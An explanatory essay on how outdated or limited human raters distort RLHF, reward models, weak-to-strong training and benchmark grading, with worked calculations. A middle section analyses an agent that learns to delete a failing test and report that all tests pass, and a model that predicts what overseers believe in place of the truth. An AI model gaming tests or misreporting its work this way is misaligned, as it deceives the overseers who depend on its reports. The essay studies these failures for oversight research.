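# When the overseer knows less than the system it oversees

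## What overseers do, and how they come to know less

Developers train and test AI models partly on human judgment. People compare a model's outputs, write the answers that a program later uses to grade the model, and decide whether it is fit for release. An overseer is a person, group or other model whose judgments serve any of these purposes. A rater, also called an "annotator" or "labeler" in the technical literature, is a person whom a developer pays or asks to judge outputs. Oversight works only as far as the overseer knows enough to judge, and an overseer may know too little because something they learned is no longer true.

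In December 2026, a rater might see two answers to whether anyone has proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. One says the problem is open. The other says the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof on November 20, 2026. The rater took a mathematics degree some years ago, remembers the hypothesis as the great unsolved problem, and knows that language models invent things, so they mark the report of a proof as false. But the report is true, and a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and Mathlib is a library of mathematics written in it.

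This rater is invented, but the change of fact is real, and stored answers cause the same mistake in practice. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites SelfAware, a 2023 test set that still listed China as the world's most populous country in 2025. A model that correctly answers India is marked wrong. In each of the five popular test sets the paper examined, at least 24 percent of the time-sensitive questions had outdated answers. Few studies look for the same problem in human raters. Most research on raters has measured people who lacked expertise or time, and those results should be applied with care to people whose knowledge is outdated.

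### How a judgment becomes training

Raters' opinions shape a model's behavior mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce outputs that people are predicted to rate highly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, raters compare different outputs for the same prompt, and each comparison produces a preference label, a record of which output the rater judged better. Second, if several raters judged the same outputs, the developer combines their labels, for instance by majority. Third, the developer trains a reward model on the labels to score any output, including outputs that no rater saw. Fourth, the model being trained, called the policy, generates new text, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure shifts the policy toward outputs that score well.

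That last step has a brake on it. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the procedure maximizes

average reward − β × (distance between the policy and the model it started from),

where β is a number that the developer chooses. A large β holds the policy close to its starting point and a small one lets it chase reward more freely. No person needs to look at the outputs at this stage. Whatever the rater believed about the Riemann hypothesis survives only as a label, and the label does not record the reason for the choice.

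Labels are also cruder than the judgments behind them. An interface may offer five or eight grades between "A is much better" and "B is much better", yet developers often reduce the answer to A or B before they train the reward model. Labels are relative too, and Lambert notes that the preferred output can be wrong, as long as the rater found it less bad than the alternative. An outdated belief therefore does harm only when it decides which output the rater prefers. If both answers call the Riemann hypothesis open, the rater chooses on clarity or tone and the old belief is harmless. It becomes harmful when the model starts to give the up-to-date answer some of the time.

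Around the time of ChatGPT's release, the standard recipe had three stages: about 10,000 mostly human-written examples to teach the model to follow instructions, then a reward model trained on about 100,000 prompts with paired outputs, then one run of reinforcement learning. By 2026 the leading models go through many rounds, and developers do much of the reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The program replaces the human rater, but somebody still has to supply the reference answer it checks the output against. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two typical collections. In QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, three to five people without a time limit settled each correct choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, people wrote an average of 34 tests for each program to pass. Neither kind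 of answer goes out of date easily, because the passages and problems don't change, whereas an answer about the world's most populous country can become wrong when populations change.

People also write the rubric, the instructions for what raters or an AI judge (a language model that grades another model's outputs) should reward. Before release, someone decides which failures are serious enough to hold a model back. Users contribute their judgment when they press a thumbs-up button or pick the better of two replies, and companies may use those clicks for training or only to compare models.

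### Four gaps that need different cures

An overseer can lack knowledge in several ways, and writers on the subject often confuse them. One is outdated knowledge, a belief that was correct when the overseer learned it and no longer is. Such a belief is easy to correct, and one sentence and a source would have been enough for the rater who was wrong about the Riemann hypothesis. It is harder to know when to supply them, because an outdated belief feels like knowledge to the rater, who therefore has no reason to look anything up.

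Missing expertise is knowledge or skill that the task requires and the overseer never had. The same theorem is an example if the question is whether the proof is valid rather than whether one exists. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of code, and no briefing equips an ordinary rater to judge it. If the developer tells the rater the verdict, the rater can only repeat it, not judge the proof independently. Even the Lean and Mathlib communities divided the work. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement, and several independent proof checkers validated the rest.

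In other cases the overseer has up-to-date knowledge and expertise but can't see the relevant information. Suppose an AI agent is asked to fix a program and reports that all tests now pass. The rater reads the report and approves it, but the agent had deleted the one test that failed. A log would have shown this, but the rating interface doesn't display it. Even an expert programmer would have approved the same report. Informing the rater helps only if someone has information about this particular output, so a general briefing would not help.

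Lastly, the judgment may be sound but about an earlier model. For example, raters in the spring might compare the outputs of a model that makes crude arithmetic errors, and rightly prefer the answers without them. In the autumn the developer trains a successor on those labels. The successor no longer makes crude errors, and its remaining faults are of a kind the spring comparisons didn't cover. The raters did their work correctly, so telling them about the change doesn't fix the labels, and the developer needs new labels on new outputs. This is why, according to Lambert, developers try to collect preference labels on outputs from the current model or its close relatives. Vendors deliver such labels in weekly batches, over six weeks in a typical contract, and data that a team cannot use in training immediately often goes stale. The mismatch between the outputs a reward model learned from and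 those it now has to score is called distribution shift. It differs from a rater's outdated belief that the new model cannot do arithmetic, which the developer can correct by telling the rater.

Instructions for raters sometimes separate these cases. The guidelines for *InterMT* (2025), a collection of human preferences over multi-turn conversations, class a time-sensitive answer as incorrect if the situation has since changed. They class questions that exceed the rater's knowledge, such as advanced coding or finance, as ungradable. The rule for missing expertise works as long as raters recognize their limits, but the rule for changed facts requires them to know the current fact. A rater who doesn't know it would follow the guideline in good faith and mark an up-to-date answer, such as the news about the Riemann hypothesis, as a factual error.

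Tiredness and haste are different from lack of knowledge, because they impair the judgment even of people who know enough. In practice, their effects are hard to separate. Wen and colleagues gave the raters they hired three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the raters' mistakes reflect time pressure at least as much as lack of knowledge.

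### What a label is for

The rater in the opening case was plainly wrong about the mathematics. Whether the label was bad depends on what the developer wanted it for, and Coyne argues that developers seldom make this explicit. He distinguishes three accounts.

On the *extension* account, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to settle. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its designers at OpenAI wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly for agreeing with them. By that standard, a rater who calls the Riemann hypothesis open does the job properly if the designers would have said the same. When the designers learn that the hypothesis has been resolved, they can simply overrule the label.

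On the *authority* account, a label counts because of who gives it. The raters are a representative sample of the public and act as a kind of small legislature. Coyne would apply this account to the question of whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He grants that there is a fact about who won, but thinks that whether to decline raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Under this account, the developer may offer ill-informed raters more to read, but may not discard their labels because of their ignorance.

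On the *evidence* account, a label is testimony about something that is true or false independently of the rater, such as whether a dose of medication is correct. Here ignorance is an error in the full sense, because testimony from someone who does not know is worth little. Coyne assigns factual accuracy to this account, and the Riemann question clearly belongs there. If designers themselves want the answers to be true, the extension account inherits the standard of truth, and the rater's ignorance matters there too. Some labels are evidence about what a community thinks, for example whether it finds a word offensive. A rater can also be out of date about those facts, because communities change their minds.

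The evidence account is therefore the right one for factual questions, and it reveals a weakness in how developers check their raters. They commonly compare raters' labels with the designers' own labels or with one another. Neither comparison detects an outdated belief that most people share. Raters who learned the same outdated fact at school will agree about it, so a majority vote will confirm it. If the designers' label is also outdated, the check will mark the one rater with current information as wrong.

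### Counting the mistakes

The false positive rate is the share of *wrong* outputs that the overseer approves, and the false negative rate is the share of *correct* outputs that the overseer rejects. When the rater in the opening case preferred "open" to the report of a proof, that single preference label contained both a false positive and a false negative.

The error rates depend on how researchers count undecided raters. Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that an output was correct, in steps of 25 percentage points, and counted only answers above 50 percent as approval. An undecided rater therefore counts as rejecting the output, which lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate.

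False negatives are easier to find than false positives because they show up as disagreements. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined 46 records from a set of arguments about the minimum wage on which OpenAI's GPT-4o or o3-mini had differed from the human annotators. The annotators were wrong in 13 of GPT-4o's supposed errors (41.9 percent) and 10 of o3-mini's (28.6 percent). The sample is small, and these are ordinary labeling errors with no sign that a fact had changed. The review covered only disagreements, so it could not find false positives, where the model and the annotators agree and are both wrong.

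Under these definitions, a rater can fall behind a model without forgetting anything. Suppose a rater always misjudges a quarter of correct outputs and a quarter of wrong ones. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 outputs from an early model that is right half the time and 1,000 from a later model that is right 90% of the time.

| | Early model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs, approved | 375 | 675 |
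| Correct outputs, rejected (false negatives) | 125 | 225 |
| Wrong outputs, approved (false positives) | 125 | 25 |
| Wrong outputs, rejected | 375 | 75 |
| Share of rejections that are mistakes | 25% | 75% |

The rater makes 250 mistakes in each column, but the share of rejections that are mistakes rises from a quarter with the early model to three quarters with the later one. If a rater errs equally often on correct and wrong outputs, most rejections are mistakes once the model's accuracy passes the rater's own, here 75 percent. Approvals become more trustworthy, rising from 75 percent correct to about 96 percent, but only because the model has improved. It is also generous to assume that the rater's accuracy stays constant, since the errors that remain in a better model may well be harder to spot. Wen and colleagues found that the false positive rate rose after RLHF even though the model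 had barely become more accurate.

On some tasks, human raters are already less accurate than AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters matched the reference label 75.1 percent of the time and a majority vote of raters 80.6 percent, while an AI rater with a search engine reached 87.7 percent. The human raters could also search the web, so outdated knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap. The researchers had recruited them for general competence rather than skill at checking facts, so the result mainly reflects missing expertise. More careful human raters had set the reference labels, so people can do better than 75 percent.

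Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise models more capable than themselves, for instance by having one model criticize another's output or having two models argue before a human judge. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer the term "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also refer to covering a large number of inputs. Researchers often test these methods by sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts then check the result. This work mainly addresses missing expertise, whereas a rater who missed the news about the Riemann hypothesis needs only a search engine and some reason to doubt their memory.

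## How a rater's mistake reaches the model

A reward model has to turn raters' choices into scores. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Every output has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a gap of about 2.2 gives 90 percent. Training infers the scores from the raters' choices, so if raters choose A nine times out of ten, the reward model learns to score A about 2.2 higher than B.

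Let A be the up-to-date answer about the Riemann hypothesis and B the answer that calls it open. Well-informed raters would prefer A with probability p, which may be below 1 because some of them would pick whichever answer was better written. Suppose that the developer's actual raters, with probability e, choose the opposite of what they would have chosen if well informed. A can then win a comparison in two ways. Either the well-informed choice is A and the rater makes it, or the well-informed choice is B and the rater reverses it. Adding the two probabilities gives

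share of labels for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the share is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, so A still wins, but by a smaller margin. With e = 0.7, the share is 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.34, and the reward model learns to score B higher than A.

How much this affects the finished model depends on β, which sets how closely the policy must stay to its starting point. With the usual measure of distance, Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). The table applies this formula to a model that initially gives A and B equally often.

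| Chance of a flipped label (e) | Labels for A | Learned score gap | Model gives A (β = 1) | Model gives A (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.20 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 1.05 | 74% | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 34% | −0.66 | 34% | 6.6% |

When the developer optimizes the policy for reward with little restraint, a shrunken gap does little harm. Even if raters flip a fifth of the labels, the model still gives the correct answer 98.5 percent of the time. If the gap is reversed, the same optimization amplifies the error, and the model gives the correct answer far less often than the raters chose it. Collecting more labels doesn't fix this. The share for A typically falls within about five percentage points of 34 percent with 100 labels and within half a point with 10,000, so the developer only becomes more confident in the wrong order.

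Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, produced this reversal in a language model. They simulated three raters for PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, and labeled each question with only one rater's answer. Then they trained the largest of their three versions of Flan-T5, an open language model, directly on the labels. Training on the true labels gave 77.8 percent accuracy. When the raters were right 90, 90 and 10 percent of the time, about 63 percent of the labels were correct and the model reached 75.1 percent. With raters at 90, 50 and 10 percent, half the labels were correct and the model was close to guessing, at 52.0 percent. With raters at 90, 10 and 10 percent, accuracy fell to 26.3 percent, far below chance.

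To correct for this, REALM estimates each rater's reliability during training. It treats a label as a mixture of the model's own prediction, with weight w, and a random guess, with weight 1 − w. For two options, this is the flip formula with w = 1 − 2e. In the worst of the three cases, REALM brought accuracy back to 76.5 percent. The two bad raters' answers followed the same inverted pattern, so judged by the labels alone, they would have seemed more reliable than the good rater. Flan-T5 presumably needed some knowledge of physics from its earlier training to identify the good one.

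This would do little to correct for the rater who missed the news about the Riemann hypothesis. REALM gives each rater one reliability score for all prompts within a task. A rater who is right about nearly everything earns a high score, so the method also treats their judgment on the changed fact as reliable.

### Majority votes and shared beliefs

A majority vote can cancel out some of the raters' mistakes, but only when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If raters judge independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time with nine raters and about 98 percent with 25. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 27 percent of the time with nine raters and about 15 percent with 25.

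With real crowd workers, training on majority labels can work less well than keeping every label. Ghiasvand and colleagues also used comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that crowd workers had labeled toxic, neutral or healthy. From several thousand workers, they kept the 150 who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. The middle-sized Flan-T5 reached 66.6 percent accuracy when they trained it on majority labels and 70.8 percent when they kept every label separate. These workers differed in skill or care, and nothing suggests that their knowledge was outdated.

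Raters who share an outdated belief don't make mistakes independently, so their average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a majority vote will work. Suppose raters are right 80 percent of the time on three quarters of the prompts, and 40 percent of the time on the remaining quarter, where many of them share an old belief. Each rater is right 70 percent of the time overall. The majority of nine such raters would be right on about 80 percent of prompts, compared with 90 percent if their mistakes were independent. Adding more raters eventually lowers accuracy toward 75 percent, because a very large panel would be right on almost all of the first three quarters and wrong on almost all of the rest.

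High overall accuracy can hide a mistake that most raters share. Suppose that 5 percent of prompts concern a fact that has changed, that 80 percent of raters hold the old belief, and that raters make no other mistakes. Their labels are then correct for the other 95 percent of prompts and a fifth of these 5 percent, or 96 percent overall. But only 20 percent of labels on the changed facts are correct, and a majority vote among nine raters lowers this to about 2 percent. A developer who looks at the average would see accuracy fall from 96 to 95 percent after the vote and might attribute the drop to chance.

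### Feedback on what the rater can see

The flip formula treats e as a fixed number. In practice a model can learn which outputs raters misjudge and produce more of them. Leon Lang and five colleagues worked out the theory of this for hidden information in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). Their rater sees only an observation, such as an agent's report, and imagines the events that could have led to it. The rater's score is an average over those possible events:

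score = sum of (how likely the rater thinks each event is, given the observation) × (the event's true value).

The agent from the previous section deletes a failing test and reports that all tests pass. Suppose a working program is worth 1, an honest report of failure 0, and a hidden fault −1. A rater who reads "all tests pass" thinks the program is 90 percent likely to work, and so scores the report 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Suppose also that an honest attempt at a repair succeeds half the time.

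| What the agent does | Average score from the rater | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the repair and reports the result honestly | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Deletes the failing test and reports success | 0.8 | −1 |

RLHF trains the agent to delete the test, even though the rater in this example has sensible values and draws reasonable conclusions from the report. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone.

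Lang and his co-authors prove a general version, which compares the policy with the highest average true value to the policy with the highest average score from raters. The second policy's average score is at least as high as the first's, and its average true value is no higher, so its score minus its value must be larger (unless some policy is best by both standards). That difference equals the amount by which raters overestimate outputs minus the amount by which they underestimate them, so going from the first policy to the second must increase overestimation, reduce underestimation, or both. In the example, overestimation rises from 0 to 1.8 and underestimation falls from 0.1 to 0.

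"When Your AIs Deceive You" calls the harmful rise in overestimation "deceptive inflation". A fall in underestimation is harmful only when the policy gives up real value to achieve it, which the paper calls "overjustification". An agent does this if, for instance, it spends its time documenting work that it should have finished. If every output is either right or wrong and the rater is always certain, overestimation is the share of all outputs that are wrong and approved. Wen and colleagues saw this kind of mistake increase after RLHF.

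The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and a single rater whose values never change and who would judge correctly if they could see everything, so it covers only errors caused by hidden information. But the rater's 90 percent estimate can also be outdated. It may have been accurate for an earlier agent that never deleted tests. If nobody tells the rater that the new agent does, they keep using the old estimate, and training teaches the agent to exploit the error.

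### Correcting for what the rater believed

A developer who knew what a rater believed could interpret the rating accordingly, as *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes. In its introductory example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows that the evaluators thought they saw a grasp can conclude that they value grasping, and then reward actual grasps.

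In their theory, a rater values certain features of an output, such as whether it is true or simple. Two equations share the same unknown values:

true worth = sum of (amount of each feature actually present) × (how much the rater values it)

rater's score = sum of (amount of each feature the rater *believes* is present) × (how much the rater values it).

The developer uses the scores and the rater's beliefs to solve the second equation for the rater's values, then puts those values into the first. Both equations still apply when the rater has read the whole output but is wrong about a feature, so the method could in principle cover missing expertise and outdated knowledge as well as hidden information.

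On the Riemann question, the rater gives the report of a proof a low score. If the developer knows that the rater thought the report was false, the score is evidence that the rater dislikes falsehoods, and the developer should train the model to give true answers, including this one. But if the developer wrongly assumes that the rater had heard about the proof, the score looks like evidence that the rater dislikes true news. To make the correction, the developer therefore needs a belief model that is right about what the rater believed of this particular output, and another source for what is true.

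Even a perfect belief model is not always enough. Lang and Forré give an example in which raters judge blocks of code for security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block is valid but has a security flaw that the rater misses. If the rater never notices a flaw in any block, the scores contain no information about how much the rater minds flaws, and a developer could even infer that the rater likes them. Now suppose the rater does notice a flaw in another block and scores it −3, but gives the block with the missed flaw a 2 because they believe it is merely valid. The difference implies that a flaw is worth −5 to the rater. The developer can then correct the second score from 2 to −3, although the rater never found that block's flaw. (The scores are invented, but the blocks and features are Lang and Forré's.) This correction can work even if raters miss many instances of a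 problem, as long as they recognize some.

No developer has a complete list of the features a rater cares about. Lang and Forré show that developers don't need the exact list if a richer set of features can stand in for it, and they suggest taking that set from the internal representations of a capable language model. A second version of the model would then have to represent what the rater believes. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier checkpoint from its training that might share the rater's blind spots. If the rater's knowledge is outdated, a model whose training text ends before the fact changed might match the rater's beliefs more closely. Lang and Forré call this part of their proposal the most speculative, and they report no experiments.

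### Learning to predict the rater

A model that can represent what its raters believe could also use that ability to please them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, used the name "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" for the underlying problem of how to get a model to report what it knows when people can't check the report. In its best-known example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while a person watches through a camera. A thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, and the person asks whether the diamond is still there. A model that reports what it knows would answer no, but one that predicts what the person would conclude from the video would answer yes. When the video is accurate, both models give the same answer, so training on those cases can't distinguish them.

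*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) discusses this worry under the name "human simulator", meaning a model that learns to output what a human would say instead of its own best prediction. Outdated labels favor a human simulator. In the earlier example, 5 percent of the labels concern changed facts, and four fifths of those are wrong, so a reward model that always favors the true answer agrees with 96 percent of all labels. One that predicts the majority belief agrees with 99 percent, because it misses only the correct labels on changed facts. Training to predict labels therefore pushes the reward model toward predicting the majority belief, if it can tell which prompts are affected.

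Whether real models do this is an empirical question. A model trained on much of the internet may already have learned more than its raters know, and a few mistaken labels might not override what it learned.

### When a model outgrows its supervisor

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tested this possibility with a small model in place of the human. They trained a small "supervisor" on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger "student" on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to see what it could do at best. If the student does better than its supervisor, they speak of weak-to-strong generalization. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

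(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (best accuracy − supervisor's accuracy).

In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6 percent accuracy. The student, a classifier on top of a newer vision model, reached 64.2 percent when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent when trained on correct ones. A student that copied AlexNet exactly would have recovered none of the gap between 56.6 and 74.9 percent, but this one recovered (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 41.5 percent of it.

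On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a supervisor of roughly GPT-2's ability labeled its training data. In reward modeling, where students learned to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people preferred, they usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024), one of the researchers, took this as some evidence that RLHF would not scale to models smarter than their raters. He added that the argument is only an analogy, since people differ from small models.

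The students picked up some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap in ability was large, the student's accuracy on the reward-modeling task often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying on language tasks by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With this term, the largest student trained by the smallest supervisor typically recovered nearly 80 percent of the gap, up from about 25 percent. The term would presumably reinforce the student's error if a fact had changed and the student was still confident of the old version.

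Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that the reason may be that a small model's mistakes are hard for a large model to imitate. Human mistakes could be much easier to imitate, because language models are trained on so much human writing.

One experiment varied the kind of mistake the supervisor made while keeping its accuracy the same. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes perfectly and ended up little better than the supervisor. In another, correct labels were flipped at random, and the student became far more accurate than the labels it had learned from. When random flips were added to the limited supervisor's labels, the student got rid of the random mistakes but kept the others.

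The flip formula explains why random and systematic mistakes have different effects. Random flips at a rate below one half shrink every gap between answers but preserve their order. The student can't predict which labels are flipped, so with enough data the rule that fits best is the correct one. A systematic mistake reverses the order on particular prompts, and a student that can recognize those prompts fits the labels better by making the mistake too. For example, if raters mark every answer that reports a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as wrong, the student can very easily learn to do the same.

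In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) calculate how a supervisor's error affects a simple kind of student, one whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. In their main case, the student's average squared error is the minimum its own limits allow, plus the part of the supervisor's error it can represent. The student filters out the rest. They construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, which is worse than the supervisor's. A developer who chooses raters by accuracy alone can therefore choose badly. Language models are not linear students, but a model trained on decades of text in which the Riemann hypothesis is open can represent that error.

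*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how, in the weak-to-strong results, a student with 60 percent accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70 percent and end up at 75. It attributes this to the two knowing different things, so the student can combine the supervisor's knowledge with its own. This suggests that a student can outgrow outdated labels only if it already has the current fact, from recent training text or from a search tool. If its training text ends before the fact changed and it has no search tool, it lacks the same fact as the rater and has no knowledge with which to correct the labels.

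### Training without human labels

If human labels hold a model back, a developer could leave them out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label its own training data, with a method they call Internal Coherence Maximization. It searches for a set of labels that fit together, and scores each set by

α × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions),

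where α is a weight that the researchers choose. Predictability rewards labels that follow a single idea the model understands, such as mathematical correctness. The penalty for contradictions stops the model from, for example, calling two different answers to the same sum correct. The search starts from a handful of random labels, often eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely given the others, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score improves. Early on it also accepts some changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck.

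The results were close to those of training on correct labels. The model judged 77.0 percent of grade-school math solutions correctly, against 78.1 percent with correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it scored 90.9 percent, against 92.0 percent. On preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, the method scored 68.0 percent, against 65.5 percent for training on ordinary crowd labels. The researchers also tested a task that models do much better than people, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators scored 60 percent, and the model scored about 80 percent without any labels.

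The TruthfulQA result matters most here because it shows that a model can separate the truth from a widely shared belief. But people have been debunking common misconceptions for years, and the model's training data probably includes the corrections. If a fact changed last month, most of the text about it supports the old version, and labels that all follow the old version would be perfectly consistent with one another.

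One of their checks complicates the rule that random mistakes do less harm. The model's own labels worked better than correct labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. The models learned from a limited number of examples in the prompt, so random mistakes had less chance to average out. The model's own mistakes may also be ones it would have made anyway.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues then tried the method at production scale. They trained one reward model on labels from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet and another on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, and used each to train an assistant. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. The grader was another reward model, built for Claude 4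 Opus, so the comparison could not reveal mistakes that the grader would score highly.

The method fails when the model has no information about what the developer wants. In a test with pairs of poems, the researchers defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this rule and did no better than guessing. More generally, the theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows that this kind of self-training succeeds when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generates the data well. After a fact changes, the model approximates that process poorly on prompts about that fact.

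Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because truth was usually the most prominent pattern in the data. They used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with a label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Most methods did well when the prompt asked about political leaning and badly when it asked about accuracy, because they found political leaning either way. On math problems, results also got worse when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. The researchers think other patterns, including what people believe, could also be more prominent than truth. A method that found what people believe instead of what is true would reproduce the raters' outdated belief without needing any raters.

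They also tested methods that train the model on easy questions with reliable labels, in the hope that it will apply what it learns to hard ones. These were no more dependable. The label-free methods were not dependable either when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as they would be if changed facts were rare. Combining the approaches helped only partly.

Li and Cai show why no amount of unlabeled data can establish whether training on a given supervisor helps. Disagreements between supervisors reveal the errors they don't share. But if every supervisor is wrong in the same way, their labels look exactly as they would if the shared belief were true. Li and Cai construct two such situations in which the same labels call for opposite decisions about whether to train on the supervisor. Any method that uses no correct labels will make the wrong decision at least half the time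 in one of them.

Correct labels remove the ambiguity. In the setting studied, the number of correct labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student. The labels must also cover the relevant prompts. In the example where 5 percent of prompts concern a changed fact, a developer who checks 200 random labels against current sources can expect about ten to concern changed facts, and about eight of those to be wrong.

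## Correct answers marked wrong because the facts changed

The earlier examples used an invented figure of 5 percent for the share of prompts about changed facts. Jiang and colleagues measured how common such facts are in five question sets that researchers often use to test models' factual knowledge: TriviaQA (2017), BoolQ and Natural Questions (both 2019), TruthfulQA (2022) and SelfAware (2023).

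They first had a language model pick out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a checkable answer that can change. The model classified each question three times, and the majority decided. On 150 questions that people had also labeled, the model found every time-sensitive one and classified 90 percent of the questions correctly.

They then looked up the current answers on July 18 and 19, 2025. A program searched Wikipedia first, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted an answer. If Wikipedia had none, the program split the question into smaller ones and searched Google up to 15 times, stopping once a model judged that it had enough information. Only 22 percent of the answers came from Wikipedia. Eight models then answered the questions, and an AI judge decided whether any two answers stated the same fact. When people checked the judge's decisions, 97 percent were correct.

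### One question, three measures

Every time-sensitive question now had a reference answer, a current answer and a model's answer. Jiang and colleagues compare them with three measures:

dataset drift score = share of questions where the reference answer differs from the current answer

evaluation misleading rate = share of questions where the model's answer matches the current answer but not the reference answer

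temporal alignment gap = (share of questions where the model matches the current answer) − (share where it matches the reference answer)

SelfAware's reference answer to its question about the most populous country is China, but the current answer is India. The table shows what each of three possible model answers to this question would add to each measure before averaging.

| Model's answer | Drift | Misleading | Alignment gap |
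|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = +1 |
| China | 1 | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Indonesia | 1 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Drift depends only on the question set, not on the model's answers. The alignment gap is the model's accuracy against current answers minus its accuracy against the reference answers. It can hide grading errors, because a current answer marked wrong and an outdated answer marked right cancel out. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer on 51.8 percent of the time-sensitive questions and the reference answer on 44.2 percent, a gap of 7.6 points. Its misleading rate, the share of questions where a current answer was marked wrong, was 19.9 percent. Outdated answers must therefore have earned credit on about 12 percent of the questions. In total, the grading was wrong on nearly a third of them, but the model's score was off by less than 8 points because most of the errors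 canceled out.

These are the results for all five sets. The last two columns are percentages of the time-sensitive questions only.

| Question set | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated reference answers | GPT-4o-mini current but marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.2% | 37.1% | 19.9% |
| BoolQ | 13.8% | 63.8% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 10.2% | 24.2% | 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 19.6% | 36.9% | 23.1% |
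| SelfAware | 11.2% | 28.3% | 22.1% |

As a share of all questions, the errors are much smaller. Outdated references caused GPT-4o-mini's current answers to be marked wrong on about 4.5 percent of TruthfulQA questions and 0.4 percent of TriviaQA questions. But the errors mostly affect the models with the most up-to-date knowledge, since only a current answer can be wrongly rejected this way. GPT-4o-mini had the highest misleading rate in four of the five sets. Llama 2, the oldest of the eight models, had a rate between 9 and 15 percent.

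The highest and lowest drift scores, 64 percent for BoolQ and 24 percent for Natural Questions, don't fit the paper's other results. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer on 77.8 percent of questions, including 17.1 percent where that answer contradicted the reference. It therefore matched both the current answer and the reference on 60.7 percent of questions, so at most 39 percent of the references can be outdated. On Natural Questions, it gave a current answer that contradicted the reference on 24 percent of questions and an outdated answer that matched the reference on another 11 percent, so at least 35 percent of the references must be outdated. The reported drift scores for both datasets equal, to two decimal places, the share of current answers that another model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave on the same dataset, which suggests a copying error. The other three drift scores, between 28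 and 37 percent, agree with the rest of the results to within about a percentage point.

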